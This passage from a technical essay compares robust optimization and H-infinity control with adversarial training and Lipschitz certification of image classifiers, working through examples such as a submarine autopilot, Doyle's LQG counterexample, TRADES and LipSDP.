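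The guarantee can also be too cautious. Poss (2013), in *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty*, points out that Γ depends on the number of uncertain coefficients in the whole problem, even if the solution uses only a few. For a 1 percent limit over 1,000 roads, the simple formula gives Γ = 96, so a route that uses 20 roads is fully protected, as in Soyster's model. Poss lets the budget depend on the number of roads in the route, which gives 13.6 for 20 roads with the same guarantee. In tests on shortest routes and network design, this lowered the cost by anywhere from less than 1 percent to 40 percent.

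### The accuracy that classifiers give up

For a classifier, the price of robustness is the loss of clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered pictures. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks and their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 networks on RobustBench's four lists with ordinary networks.

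| Data and perturbation radius | Most robust network: clean accuracy | Same network under AutoAttack | Best ordinary network | Average loss against the same architecture, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, maximum norm, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 |

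The last column is the fairer measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, since the best ordinary networks often have different architectures. It includes only networks for which Bunzel found the ordinary accuracy of the same architecture, which is all 30 on ImageNet but only 10 of 38 on CIFAR-100. In 2022, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* trained the same networks with and without adversarial training and put the loss at about 10 percent.

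The leaderboard's newest network dates from 2024, and its four most robust networks all come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modified networks that others had already trained adversarially. When a value inside the network is close to its average over the training pictures, the method replaces it with that average. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 73.7 to 75.3 percent and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The replacement also makes the network flat around the average, which can mislead gradient attacks, as rounding the pixels did. One of AutoAttack's four attacks uses no gradients, which partly guards against this.

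The list omits a higher ImageNet result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images and reached 71.0 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius.

### A weight for robustness

In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and co-workers, among them Laurent El Ghaoui, introduced TRADES, a training method with an explicit dial. They split the error rate under attack into the ordinary error rate and the share of pictures that the network labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. TRADES minimizes a substitute for each part:

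$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network gives to the labels, and $D$ measures how much the perturbation changes them. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight λ from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6 to 84.9 percent and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.1 to 56.6 percent.

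After solving Bertsimas and Sim's linear program, the designer can calculate how much a slightly larger budget Γ would worsen the objective from the dual variable $z$ and the constraint's own multiplier. With TRADES, the designer has to train another network to see the effect of changing λ, and no value of λ comes with a guarantee.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker alters a share $q$ of the pictures, the overall accuracy is $(1-q)$ times the clean accuracy plus $q$ times the accuracy under attack. The higher TRADES weight gains 7.5 points under attack and loses 3.7 points on clean pictures, so it raises overall accuracy only if $q$ is above about a third. Assuming that attacks always fool the best ordinary network, the most robust network is more accurate overall when $q$ is above 7 percent on CIFAR-10 and above 16 percent on ImageNet. These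 thresholds treat all mistakes as equally harmful, and would be lower if the mistakes that attackers cause do more harm.

*Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks training methods by the mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, which amounts to assuming that $q = 1/2$. Bunzel does not combine the two accuracies because any single score leaves out information.

### Does accuracy have to fall?

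In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and co-workers, including Mądry, constructed an example in which robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. As in the earlier example, each picture has one strong pixel and 10,000 faint ones, but the strong pixel now has the wrong value in 5 percent of the pictures. In a version with cats and dogs, the strong pixel's right value is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and each faint pixel averages 0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Adding up the faint pixels gives the right answer on 99.9 percent of unaltered pictures, but on only 0.1 percent if an attacker with ε = 0.06 shifts every cat's faint pixels to a dog's averages and every dog's to a cat's. The strong pixel alone gives the right answer on 95 percent of pictures, with or without the attack.

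In this example, no classifier can be highly accurate on both unaltered and attacked pictures. An attacked cat with the right first pixel looks exactly like an unaltered dog with the wrong one. A classifier with high accuracy on unaltered pictures must call most such pictures dogs, so it mislabels most of the attacked cats, which are 19 times as common as those dogs. Each point of error on unaltered pictures allows at most 19 points of accuracy under attack. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy on unaltered pictures can reach at most 19 percent under attack, however much data it learns from.

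Yao-Yuan Yang and co-workers, again including Zhang, replied in 2020 that real image classes do not overlap in this way. In the CIFAR-10 training set, any two pictures with different labels differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel, more than three times the 0.063 difference that two perturbations of 8/255 can close. If classes are that far apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust, for example by giving each picture the label of the nearest class. Yang's group concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from the training methods, which either fail to make the network's output vary slowly enough or generalize poorly.

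The measured distances cannot settle whether accuracy must be traded for robustness, because a finite sample in many dimensions is almost always well separated. The trade-off is provable in the constructed example, yet among 60,000 pictures drawn from it, the closest cat and dog would typically differ by more than 4 in some pixel, over thirty times the 0.12 gap that two perturbations can close. Even if the robust classifier in Yang's argument exists, it may be impossible to find from the available pictures. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training picture is robust around the training pictures but classifies new photographs badly.

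Later results partly support Yang's group. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network on the leaderboard beats Mądry's 2017 network by 6.3 points on unaltered images and by 29.5 points under attack, even though it faced a stronger set of attacks. Much of the early loss of accuracy on unaltered images was therefore avoidable. The remaining 5.9-point gap between the most robust network and the best ordinary one may be avoidable too, but nobody has shown how.

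### No probability comes with ε

The perturbation radius plays the same role as $\hat a_j$, the largest error in one coefficient. Adversarial training in the maximum norm lets every pixel change by the full radius, which corresponds to Γ = $n$. Setting Γ = 33.9 protects against almost all errors in 200 coefficients, but a smaller set may not protect as well in adversarial training.

That reasoning assumes independent errors, but an attacker chooses all the errors together. In the constructed example, the faint pixels of an average cat add up to 300. If each faint pixel independently moved up or down by 0.06 at random, the bound above with Ω = 50 shows that the sum would fall to zero with probability at most $e^{-1250}$. An attacker who lowers every faint pixel by 0.06 always brings the sum to −300. A budget of about 234 pixels keeps the chance of failure from random changes below 1 percent,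 but the attacker can change all 10,000.

The deterministic half of Bertsimas and Sim's guarantee does carry over. At 0.06 per pixel, lowering the sum from 300 to zero takes 5,000 pixels, so no attack that changes fewer can fool the classifier on that cat. Limiting the number of altered pixels is a reasonable way to model an attacker who can tamper with only part of a picture, but the limit is an assumption about what the attacker can do and doesn't involve a probability.

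The 75.3 percent accuracy under AutoAttack is the probability that the model classifies a randomly chosen test picture correctly despite the attacks. It doesn't measure how rare damaging perturbations are for the pictures on which the attacks failed.

### Tolerating a few bad perturbations

Alexander Robey and three co-workers reintroduced probability in 2022 with probabilistically robust learning. The designer chooses a distribution of perturbations, such as uniform noise in the norm ball, and a share $v$ of them on which the classifier may fail. Training then replaces the maximum loss over the ball with the lowest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most $v$. With 100 random perturbations of a picture and $v$ = 5 percent, this is roughly the sixth-highest loss. Setting $v$ to zero recovers the worst case, except for perturbations that the distribution produces with probability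 zero. This level is hard to minimize, so the method instead minimizes an upper bound, the average loss over the worst share $v$ of perturbations.

This removes the trade-off in the constructed example. Uniform noise of up to 0.06 per pixel typically shifts the sum of the faint pixels by about 3.5, while the attack shifts it by 600. If $v$ is 1 percent, the classifier that adds them up still counts as robust on 99.8 percent of the pictures, but it is as vulnerable to an attacker as before. In the group's tests on CIFAR-10, the new method kept nearly all the clean accuracy of ordinary training, but accuracy under PGD was close to zero. The method suits sensor noise or changing light, where nobody is searching for the worst case.

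Control engineers had taken a similar step. In the scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the mid-2000s, the planner draws random values of the uncertain data and requires the constraints to hold for each of them. The errors need not be independent or symmetric, and nobody needs a formula for their distribution. If the problem is convex with $d$ decision variables, a sufficient number of draws is

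$$N\ge\frac{2}{v}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+d\Big),$$

where β is now the chance that the draws were unrepresentative and the solution fails on more than a share $v$ of the possible data. For ten variables, $v$ = 1 percent and β of one in a million, this comes to 4,764 draws.

The formula does not apply to training a neural network because the problem is not convex. Even if it did, a network with ten million weights would need about two billion draws.

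Checking a finished network takes far fewer random draws, because the draws no longer influence the weights. If 1,375 random perturbations of a picture all leave the label unchanged, then with the same confidence at most 1 percent of such perturbations would change it, whatever the size of the network. An attacker, however, needs only one perturbation that changes the label.

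## Why did control engineers design for the worst case?

Control engineers learned to distrust averages, even without an attacker, because a small error inside a feedback loop can grow on its own.

In a feedback loop, a controller measures a system, acts on it, and then measures the result of its own action. Engineers call the controlled system the plant. Suppose an autopilot keeps a submarine at a set depth. Once a minute it reads the depth error $e_t$ in metres and orders a correction of $K$ times that error. The vessel carries out $b$ times the order, and waves add a disturbance $w_t$:

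$$e_{t+1} = (1-bK)\,e_t + w_t.$$

The loop is stable if bounded disturbances can cause only bounded errors, which here requires $bK$ to lie between 0 and 2. The designer's model has $b = 1$. With $K = 1.8$, an error of 10 metres becomes −8, then 6.4, then −5.1, and dies away. If $b$ is really 1.2, 20 percent higher than in the model, the same error grows to −11.6, then 13.5, then −15.6. A gentler autopilot with $K = 1$ would stay stable for any $b$ between 0 and 2.

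### The controller that was best on average

The optimal control theory of the 1960s was LQG, short for linear, quadratic and Gaussian. The designer assumes a linear model with normally distributed disturbances and measurement noise of known strength, chooses weights for the squared errors and squared control actions, and minimizes the average of their weighted sum. The best controller has two parts, which Bernhardsson and Åström write out in *Control System Design*. A filter estimates the plant's state (the variables that determine its future, such as position and speed) from the noisy measurements, and the control action is a fixed linear function of that estimate.

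Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall that an LQG controller designed for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft was also disappointing. LQG theory had no measure of how much model error a controller could tolerate.

In 1975 P. K. Wong, a student at MIT, studied the version of the LQG controller that measures the whole state exactly and so needs no filter. He proved that it stays stable if the effect of the control drops by up to half or grows by any factor. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, showed that the full LQG controller, which includes the filter, has no such guarantee.

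His counterexample is an unstable plant with two state variables. The control $u$ acts on the second, a disturbance $w$ hits both, and the controller sees only the first, with noise $v$:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w,\qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w,\qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

The dot means the rate of change. The cost is the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$, and the disturbance is σ times as strong as the measurement noise. The optimal control is $-f$ times the sum of the two estimated states, and the filter corrects each estimate by $d$ times the surprise in the measurement, where

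$$f = 2+\sqrt{4+q},\qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

Suppose the control's real effect is $m$ times what the model assumes. Stability requires $1 + (1-m)fd$ to be positive, so $m$ must stay below $1 + 1/(fd)$. If $q$ and σ are both 60, then $f$ and $d$ are both 10, and the loop becomes unstable when the control is 1 percent stronger than expected. Raising $q$ and σ to 9,996 shrinks this margin to about 0.01 percent, and no choice of $q$ and σ in this example raises the margin above 6.25 percent. With exact measurements of both variables and $f = 10$, the loop would be stable for every $m$ above 0.2.

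Doyle pointed out that designers had often made $q$ or σ large to make a controller less sensitive. He suggested instead designing the filter for fictitious noise and accepting that it would no longer be optimal for the real noise. This works in the example. Designing the filter for a disturbance of intensity $10^{12}$ that enters only where the control does gives a loop that, with $f = 10$, tolerates a control about 70 times too strong.

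### A theorem that needs only the size of the unknown

Fixing one design does not show which model errors a loop can survive in general, but a simple answer already existed. *On the Input-Output Stability of Time-Varying Nonlinear Feedback Systems* (Zames, 1966) gives conditions on the separate parts of a loop that keep the whole loop bounded, without assuming that the parts are linear or constant in time. Under the best-known condition, the small-gain theorem, a loop of two stable blocks is stable if the product of their gains (their largest amplification factors) is less than 1.

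For constant gains the proof takes a few lines. Let a signal pass through a known block that multiplies it by 0.8, then through an unknown block that multiplies it by $g$, and then return to the start. A disturbance of size $D$ comes back as $0.8g\,D$ after one trip and as $(0.8g)^2D$ after two. With $r = 0.8|g|$, all the echoes together are at most

$$D\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{D}{1-r},$$

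provided that $r$ is less than 1, which means that $|g|$ is less than 1.25. So the loop is stable for every unknown block of gain below 1.25. At $g = 1.25$ each echo is as large as the last, and the sum has no limit. The effect of a disturbance also grows long before that point, to 5 times its size at $g = 1$ and 25 times at $g = 1.2$.

The unknown block need not be a constant. Suppose it can change over time or respond nonlinearly, as long as its output is never more than $g$ times the size of its input, with $g$ now a positive number. The signal $x$ entering the known block is the disturbance plus what comes back, so over any finite stretch of time

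$$\|x\| \le \|D\| + 0.8g\,\|x\|,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \|x\| \le \frac{\|D\|}{1-0.8g}.$$

The designer needs to know only how large the model error can be. Safonov and Fan quote Zames's 1966 remark that one might make useful assessments "from only coarse information about a system". Control theorists nevertheless treated the theorem as a curiosity of nonlinear theory for about a decade.

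Robust control showed that the small-gain condition is also necessary to guarantee stability when any block up to a certain gain may occur. If a loop fails the condition, at least one of those blocks will destabilize it.

### The H-infinity norm

For linear systems there is a convenient way to compute gain. Feed a stable linear system a sine wave and, once it settles, it returns a sine wave of the same frequency with a different height. The ratio of the heights at frequency ω is $|G(i\omega)|$, and the H-infinity norm is its peak:

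$$\|G\|_\infty = \max_{\omega}|G(i\omega)| = \max_{u\ne0}\frac{\|y\|_2}{\|u\|_2},\qquad \|u\|_2=\sqrt{\int_0^\infty u(t)^2\,dt}.$$

(A supremum replaces the maximum if the system only approaches its peak.) The first equality is the definition. The second means that the peak is also the largest possible gain when a signal's size is measured by $\|\cdot\|_2$, the square root of its energy. Scherer states this second equality in *Theory of Robust Control* for systems with any number of inputs and outputs. The H refers to the mathematician Hardy, who introduced the space of functions on which the norm is defined.

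The submarine with $K = 1.8$ and an accurate model follows $e_{t+1} = -0.8e_t + w_t$. A constant push of 1 metre a minute causes an error of $1/1.8 \approx 0.56$ metres. A push that alternates between 1 and −1 causes the peak error, $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ metres. Random pushes with a standard deviation of 1, independent from minute to minute, cause errors with a standard deviation of 1.67.

If the waves are random, 1.67 is a fair summary of their effect. The worst-case gain of 5 matters when the disturbance comes from an error in the model. If $b = 1+\Delta$, where Δ is the model error, the autopilot's order passes through Δ and changes the depth, which changes the next order. An alternating signal of size 1 leaving Δ produces a depth error of size 5, and so an order of size $1.8\times5 = 9$. The small-gain theorem therefore guarantees stability for any Δ smaller than 1/9 in size. At $\Delta = 1/9$,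 the product $bK$ reaches its limit of 2.

Kenneth Arrow objected to Wald's minimax rule because Nature has no motive to pick the worst state. But a feedback loop can reach its worst frequency without anyone choosing it, because waves contain a little of every frequency. If the loop amplifies one of them on every pass, that component eventually becomes much larger than all the others.

### Minimizing a peak

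Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, proposed designing controllers by minimizing a peak. Let $P$ be the plant, $C$ the controller, and $v$ a disturbance added to the output $z$. The loop gives $z = v - PCz$, so

$$z = S\,v,\qquad S=\frac{1}{1+PC}.$$

The function $S$ is the sensitivity. If $PC = 9$ at some frequency, feedback reduces disturbances there to a tenth of their original size. Feedback also reduces the effect of errors in the plant model. If the plant is 10 percent weaker than its model, the response to commands, $PC/(1+PC)$, falls only from 0.900 to 0.890.

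The older theory minimized an average of $|S|^2$ over frequencies, weighted by the power of the disturbance at each one. One of Zames's complaints was that this power is often unknown. In audio equipment, for example, the disturbance may be any one of many narrow bands of sound between 20 and 20,000 hertz, but the average treats it as a single wide band.

He considered the second complaint more serious. A loop multiplies the gains of its blocks, and the average gain of a product can be far larger than the product of the average gains. Suppose two blocks each amplify signals fivefold in the same 1 percent of a frequency range and pass nothing else. Each has a root-mean-square gain of $\sqrt{0.01\times25} = 0.5$ over the range, so the product of the two averages is only 0.25. Yet a signal in the narrow band grows 25-fold on each trip around the loop, and the loop can be unstable. Peak gains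 avoid this problem because $\|PQ\|_\infty \le \|P\|_\infty\|Q\|_\infty$ always holds, and the small-gain theorem depends on that inequality.

Zames considered the worst case over a ball of possible plants because he could work out how a feedback loop would change that ball. He thought the ball might well be a cruder description of uncertainty than a probability distribution.

Minimizing the plain peak of $|S|$ is useless, however. No real plant responds to very fast commands, so $S$ approaches 1 at high frequencies whatever the controller does, and its peak can never be below 1. Designers therefore choose a weight $W$, usually large at low frequencies, and minimize the peak of $|WS|$. Some plants first move the wrong way, as an aircraft may when it sinks briefly after the pilot pulls up. Such a plant cannot correct errors faster than it recovers from that movement, which limits how small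 the weighted peak can be. If the weight falls off above frequency $k$ and the plant recovers at rate $\beta$, the smallest possible weighted peak is $k/(k+\beta)$, which is 0.1 when $\beta$ is nine times $k$ and 0.5 when they are equal.

Feedback involves a tradeoff even for plants without this defect. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* describes the "waterbed effect", in which the integral of $\ln|S|$ over all frequencies is zero for a wide class of stable plants and controllers. If feedback halves disturbances over a band 10 units wide, for example, it must amplify them elsewhere, such as by 41 percent over a band 20 units wide.

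A small sensitivity $S$ also doesn't protect against every model error. *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization* (Kwakernaak, 1993) derives the condition for stability under model errors from the small-gain theorem. If the model may be wrong by up to a fraction $r$ at each frequency, the loop stays stable under all such errors exactly when $r|T|$ is below 1 at every frequency, where $T = 1-S$. Where $|T|$ is 0.9, the model may be wrong by up to about 111 percent, but where $|T|$ peaks at 3, it may be wrong by only about 33 percent. Zames warned that the filters in his main example were very sensitive to plant errors and practical only with an accurate model. A robust design therefore has to limit both $S$ and $T$.

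### Two equations for the controller

The first general method for computing such controllers, from 1984, required solving several large matrix equations and produced complicated controllers. Doyle, Keith Glover, Pramod Khargonekar and Bruce Francis published much simpler formulas in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (1989). The designer picks a number γ and looks for a controller that keeps the H-infinity norm of the closed loop below it. Such a controller exists exactly when two Riccati equations (quadratic equations whose unknown is a matrix) have positive definite stabilizing solutions $X$ and $Y$, and the largest eigenvalue of $XY$ is below γ². The designer then lowers γ until the test fails. The conference version, *State-space solutions to standard H_2 and H_∞ control problems* (1988), notes that the controller has as many state variables as the plant and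 a structure similar to LQG.

The submarine shows how the test works. Let the controller now act continuously, so that the depth error obeys $\dot x = u + w_1$ and the gauge reads $y = x + w_2$. The aim is to keep the combined energy of $x$ and $u$ below γ² times the combined energy of $w_1$ and $w_2$. Both Riccati equations reduce to

$$X^2\Big(1-\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\Big) = 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad XY = X^2 = \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2-1}.$$

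This is below γ² only if γ² is greater than 2, so no controller can bring the gain below $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. As γ grows, $X$ approaches 1 and the controller approaches the LQG controller. The table compares four designs. The average cost is the mean of $x^2+u^2$ when both disturbances are random noise of unit strength at all frequencies.

| Controller | Largest gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
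| LQG | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| Standard H-infinity design, γ = 2 | 1.84 | 2.38 |
| Standard H-infinity design, γ = 1.5 | 1.50 | 7.12 |
| Smallest possible gain, $u = -\sqrt2\,y$ | 1.41 | Unlimited |

Lowering the largest gain by about a quarter raises the average cost by 19 percent, and lowering it much further raises the average cost far more. The last controller has the same gain of $\sqrt2$ at every frequency, just as Wald's minimax estimate of a proportion has the same risk for every proportion. Because this controller passes on measurement noise at all frequencies, its average cost is infinite. A designer would normally accept a largest gain well above the minimum.

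### An opponent who pays for energy

The same equations describe a game. In *H-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems* (1995), Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard treat the disturbance as an opponent of the controller. It wants large errors but pays γ² for each unit of energy it uses. If the submarine's depth gauge is perfect, the two sides play for

$$J = \int_0^\infty \big(x^2 + u^2 - \gamma^2 w^2\big)\,dt,\qquad \dot x = u + w,$$

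which the controller wants to make small and the disturbance wants to make large. Take $X$ from the Riccati equation above. The rate of change of $Xx^2$ is $2Xx(u+w)$, and completing the squares gives

$$x^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2 = -\frac{d}{dt}\big(Xx^2\big) + (u+Xx)^2 - \gamma^2\Big(w-\frac{Xx}{\gamma^2}\Big)^2.$$

When we integrate from a starting error $x_0$ until the error has died away, the first term contributes $Xx_0^2$, whatever the players do. The controller does best by making the first square zero with $u = -Xx$, and the disturbance does best by making the second one zero with $w = Xx/\gamma^2$. These two choices form a saddle point.

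If the vessel starts with no error and the controller uses $u=-Xx$, then $J$ is at most zero for every disturbance. The energy of $x$ and $u$ together therefore never exceeds γ² times the energy of $w$, which is the gain bound. For γ ≤ 1 the equation has no solution, and below 1 the penalty on the disturbance's energy is so small that a disturbance can make $J$ arbitrarily large. If the gauge is noisy, the controller also has to estimate $x$, which adds the second Riccati equation and the condition on $XY$.

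Sinha and colleagues later penalized an attacker for distance in the same way that control engineers penalize a disturbance for its size. In both cases, a large enough penalty makes the opponent's problem concave. For a linear plant with a quadratic objective, the designer can calculate the exact penalty at which this happens. *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator* (Rawlings and Mannini, 2025) studies the version that puts a fixed limit on the size of the disturbance instead of penalizing it.

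Game theory entered control theory before H-infinity methods did. Safonov and Fan credit a 1967 paper by J. Medanic with applying game theory to uncertain plants, and a 1977 paper by E. F. Mageirou and Y. C. Ho with an optimal small-gain theory that others rediscovered ten years later.

### One norm for noise and model error

Control engineers adopted H-infinity methods mainly to keep systems stable despite model error, according to Doyle's *Robust and Optimal Control* (1996). The worst-case treatment of noise followed from that choice. Doyle wrote that a view in which adversarial noise excites the peak frequency "would seem misguided", except that it let engineers treat noise and model error together: "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything."

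Engineers can treat disturbances and model errors together using a method that Doyle, Joseph Wall and Gunter Stein described in 1982. Suppose the designer wants the gain from disturbance to error to stay below 0.8. The designer adds an imaginary block that takes the error and feeds it back as the disturbance. By the small-gain theorem and its converse, the gain is below 0.8 exactly when the loop would remain stable for every such block of gain up to 1.25. The performance requirement thus becomes a requirement for stability against one more, fictitious model error, so a single test can cover both performance and stability. Because the real and fictitious errors enter the loop in different places, the exact test must account for structured uncertainty, meaning uncertainty known to enter in particular places or forms.

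For years, using averages meant that the two demands needed different mathematics. Researchers in the late 1980s and 1990s tried to return to a random model of noise while still assuming the worst case for the plant. Doyle reports that Fernando Paganini's 1996 thesis led to a convex test for this combination, although questions remained about how to design controllers with it. The test measures a controller's response to typical random noise under the worst plant in the allowed set. Adversarial training similarly combines an average with a worst case.

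## Do gain bounds from control theory carry over to neural networks?

Most classifiers have no feedback loop to amplify a disturbance, but a disturbance can still grow as it passes through the layers. For a fixed input $x$, we can treat a perturbation $\delta$ as the input signal and the change in the network's scores, $F(x+\delta)-F(x)$, as the output signal. The gain is the largest ratio of the output signal's size to the input signal's size. The largest gain over all inputs $x$ is the network's Lipschitz constant $L$.

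### From a gain to a certificate

In the Euclidean norm, a perturbation δ changes the vector of scores by a length of at most $L\|\delta\|$. The top class $y$ loses its lead over another class $j$ fastest when $F_y$ falls and $F_j$ rises by the same amount. Each score then moves by $1/\sqrt2$ of the total length, so the lead shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. No perturbation shorter than

$$r=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

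can change the answer. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this and used it to certify networks that were too large for the verifiers of the time.

For a classifier with a single score, the $\sqrt2$ drops out. The two-pixel classifier has the score $2x_1-x_2$, so its constant is $\sqrt5$. Cat A has a score of 0.25, which gives a radius of $0.25/\sqrt5\approx0.112$. This radius equals Cat A's distance from the decision boundary because the score is linear.

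Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies both the lead and $L$ by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. A network without a loop therefore has no critical gain, whereas the small-gain theorem requires the gain around a loop to stay below 1. A large lead alone does not show that a network is robust. In an example from *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary 56-layer network gives the right class of a CIFAR-10 picture a lead of 10.2, but the lead disappears within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same picture.

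### Multiplying the layers

Computing $L$ exactly is hard, so in 2013 Szegedy's group bounded it by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, as an engineer multiplies the gains of blocks in series. A ReLU unit has a constant of 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the constant is the spectral norm of $W$, the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector. The group's bounds were very large.

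The product can be too large even for a tiny network. The network

$$f(x)=\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)$$

always returns $x$, so its constant is 1. Its first layer turns $x$ into $(x,-x)$, which is $\sqrt2$ times as long, and its last layer also has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$. The product bound is therefore 2. The last layer could double the signal only if both units were on, but one of them is always off. Ten copies of this network in a row still return $x$, and their product bound is 1,024.

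Tsuzuku's group measured how loose the product bound was on a network for MNIST digits. After ordinary training, the bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The median certified radius was 0.012, while a standard attack needed a median perturbation size of 0.97.

They then trained the network to suit this loose bound, as Wong and Kolter did with their triangles. During training, they add $\sqrt2\,cL$ to the score of every wrong class, where $c$ is the radius the designer wants. The right class must still score highest, which rewards both a larger lead and a smaller $L$. After this training, the bound was only 1.42 times the steepest slope found, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02.

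If all 784 pixels of a digit change by the same amount, a Euclidean radius of 1.02 covers changes of only up to $1.02/\sqrt{784}\approx0.036$ per pixel. On the same network, Wong and Kolter's certificates covered most digits for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, but they took far more computation.

### What a unit can and cannot do

In 1997 Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer gave control engineers a common way to describe a component that is hard to analyse. An integral quadratic constraint is an inequality, quadratic in the component's input signal $v$ and output signal $w$, that holds for every pair of signals the component can produce. For a component with a gain of at most $g$, one such constraint is

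$$\int_0^\infty \big(g^2v^2-w^2\big)\,dt\ge0.$$

If the output always lies between zero and the input, then $\int w(v-w)\,dt\ge0$ holds as well. An engineer can add several constraints together, each with its own nonnegative multiplier. Under mild conditions, the loop is stable if its linear part satisfies the reverse inequality with some margin at every frequency. The small-gain theorem is the special case that uses only the first constraint.

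For a Lipschitz constant, the signals are changes. If the input of a ReLU unit changes by $a$, its output changes by some $b$ between 0 and $a$, so $b(a-b)\ge0$. This is more informative than the unit's gain, which would also allow $b=-a$. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a method called LipSDP. For a network with one hidden layer and output weights $W_1$, it looks for the smallest $L$ and for multipliers $t_i\ge0$ such that

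$$\|W_1b\|^2+2\sum_i t_i\,b_i(a_i-b_i)\;\le\;L^2\|\delta\|^2$$

for every input change δ and every vector $b$, where $a_i$ is the resulting change in the input of unit $i$. The sum is never negative for changes that the real units can produce, so $\|W_1b\|$ is at most $L\|\delta\|$. Finding the best multipliers is a semidefinite program, as it was for the robust quadratic constraints that the S-lemma handles.

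Change the minus sign in the small network to a plus, so that it computes $\max(x,0)+\max(-x,0)=|x|$. The constant is still 1 and the product bound is still 2. The two units receive changes of δ and −δ, and with both multipliers equal to 1 the left side becomes

$$(b_1+b_2)^2+2b_1(\delta-b_1)+2b_2(-\delta-b_2)=\delta^2-(\delta-b_1+b_2)^2\le\delta^2.$$

This proves that $L=1$. With the minus sign, however, LipSDP also gives 2. It uses only the weights, so its bound must also hold for $\max(x+1,0)-\max(1-x,0)$, which has the same weights and equals $2x$ between −1 and 1. No method that ignores the constants added inside the units can prove a smaller bound.

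LipSDP's running time grows quickly with network size. On a nine-core computer, with one multiplier per unit, it took 5 seconds for a layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for a layer of 3,000. It also took about 12 minutes for 500 layers of 100 units each, but only because Fazlyab's group split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied their bounds, which brings back some of the looseness.

The group also proposed a more accurate version with extra multipliers for pairs of units. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this version is wrong, though the versions without pairs are sound. The paired version assumes that if one unit's input rises more than another's, its output rises at least as much as the other's. But if one ReLU unit's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1, only the second unit's output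 changes. Pauli's group built a two-unit network that resembles a cosine and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1, for which the paired version would certify any positive constant.

*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) computes the same bounds as LipSDP by using the many zeros in the problem's matrix. But according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods of this kind still scale much worse than multiplying norms. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports that adding matrix inequalities to training tightened the bound on CIFAR-10 from 35.45 to 13.58.

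### Networks with a built-in limit

A designer can avoid estimating the network's Lipschitz constant by bounding it before training. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and training only has to widen the gap between the correct class's score and the others.

In 2017 Moustapha Cisse and co-workers introduced Parseval networks, which are trained with a penalty proportional to $\|W^\top W-I\|^2$ for each weight matrix. The penalty is zero when $W$ is orthogonal and so preserves the length of every vector. Brau's group notes that a penalty only pulls the weights towards orthogonality, so the Lipschitz constant may end up above 1. Tsuzuku's group adds that batch normalization can cancel the penalty's effect.

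Later methods make the limit exact by computing each weight matrix from free parameters. The Cayley transform takes any matrix $A$ with $A^\top=-A$ and returns the orthogonal matrix $(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)$. For example,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{gives}\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

which is a rotation. Training can change the 0.5 freely, because every value gives a rotation.

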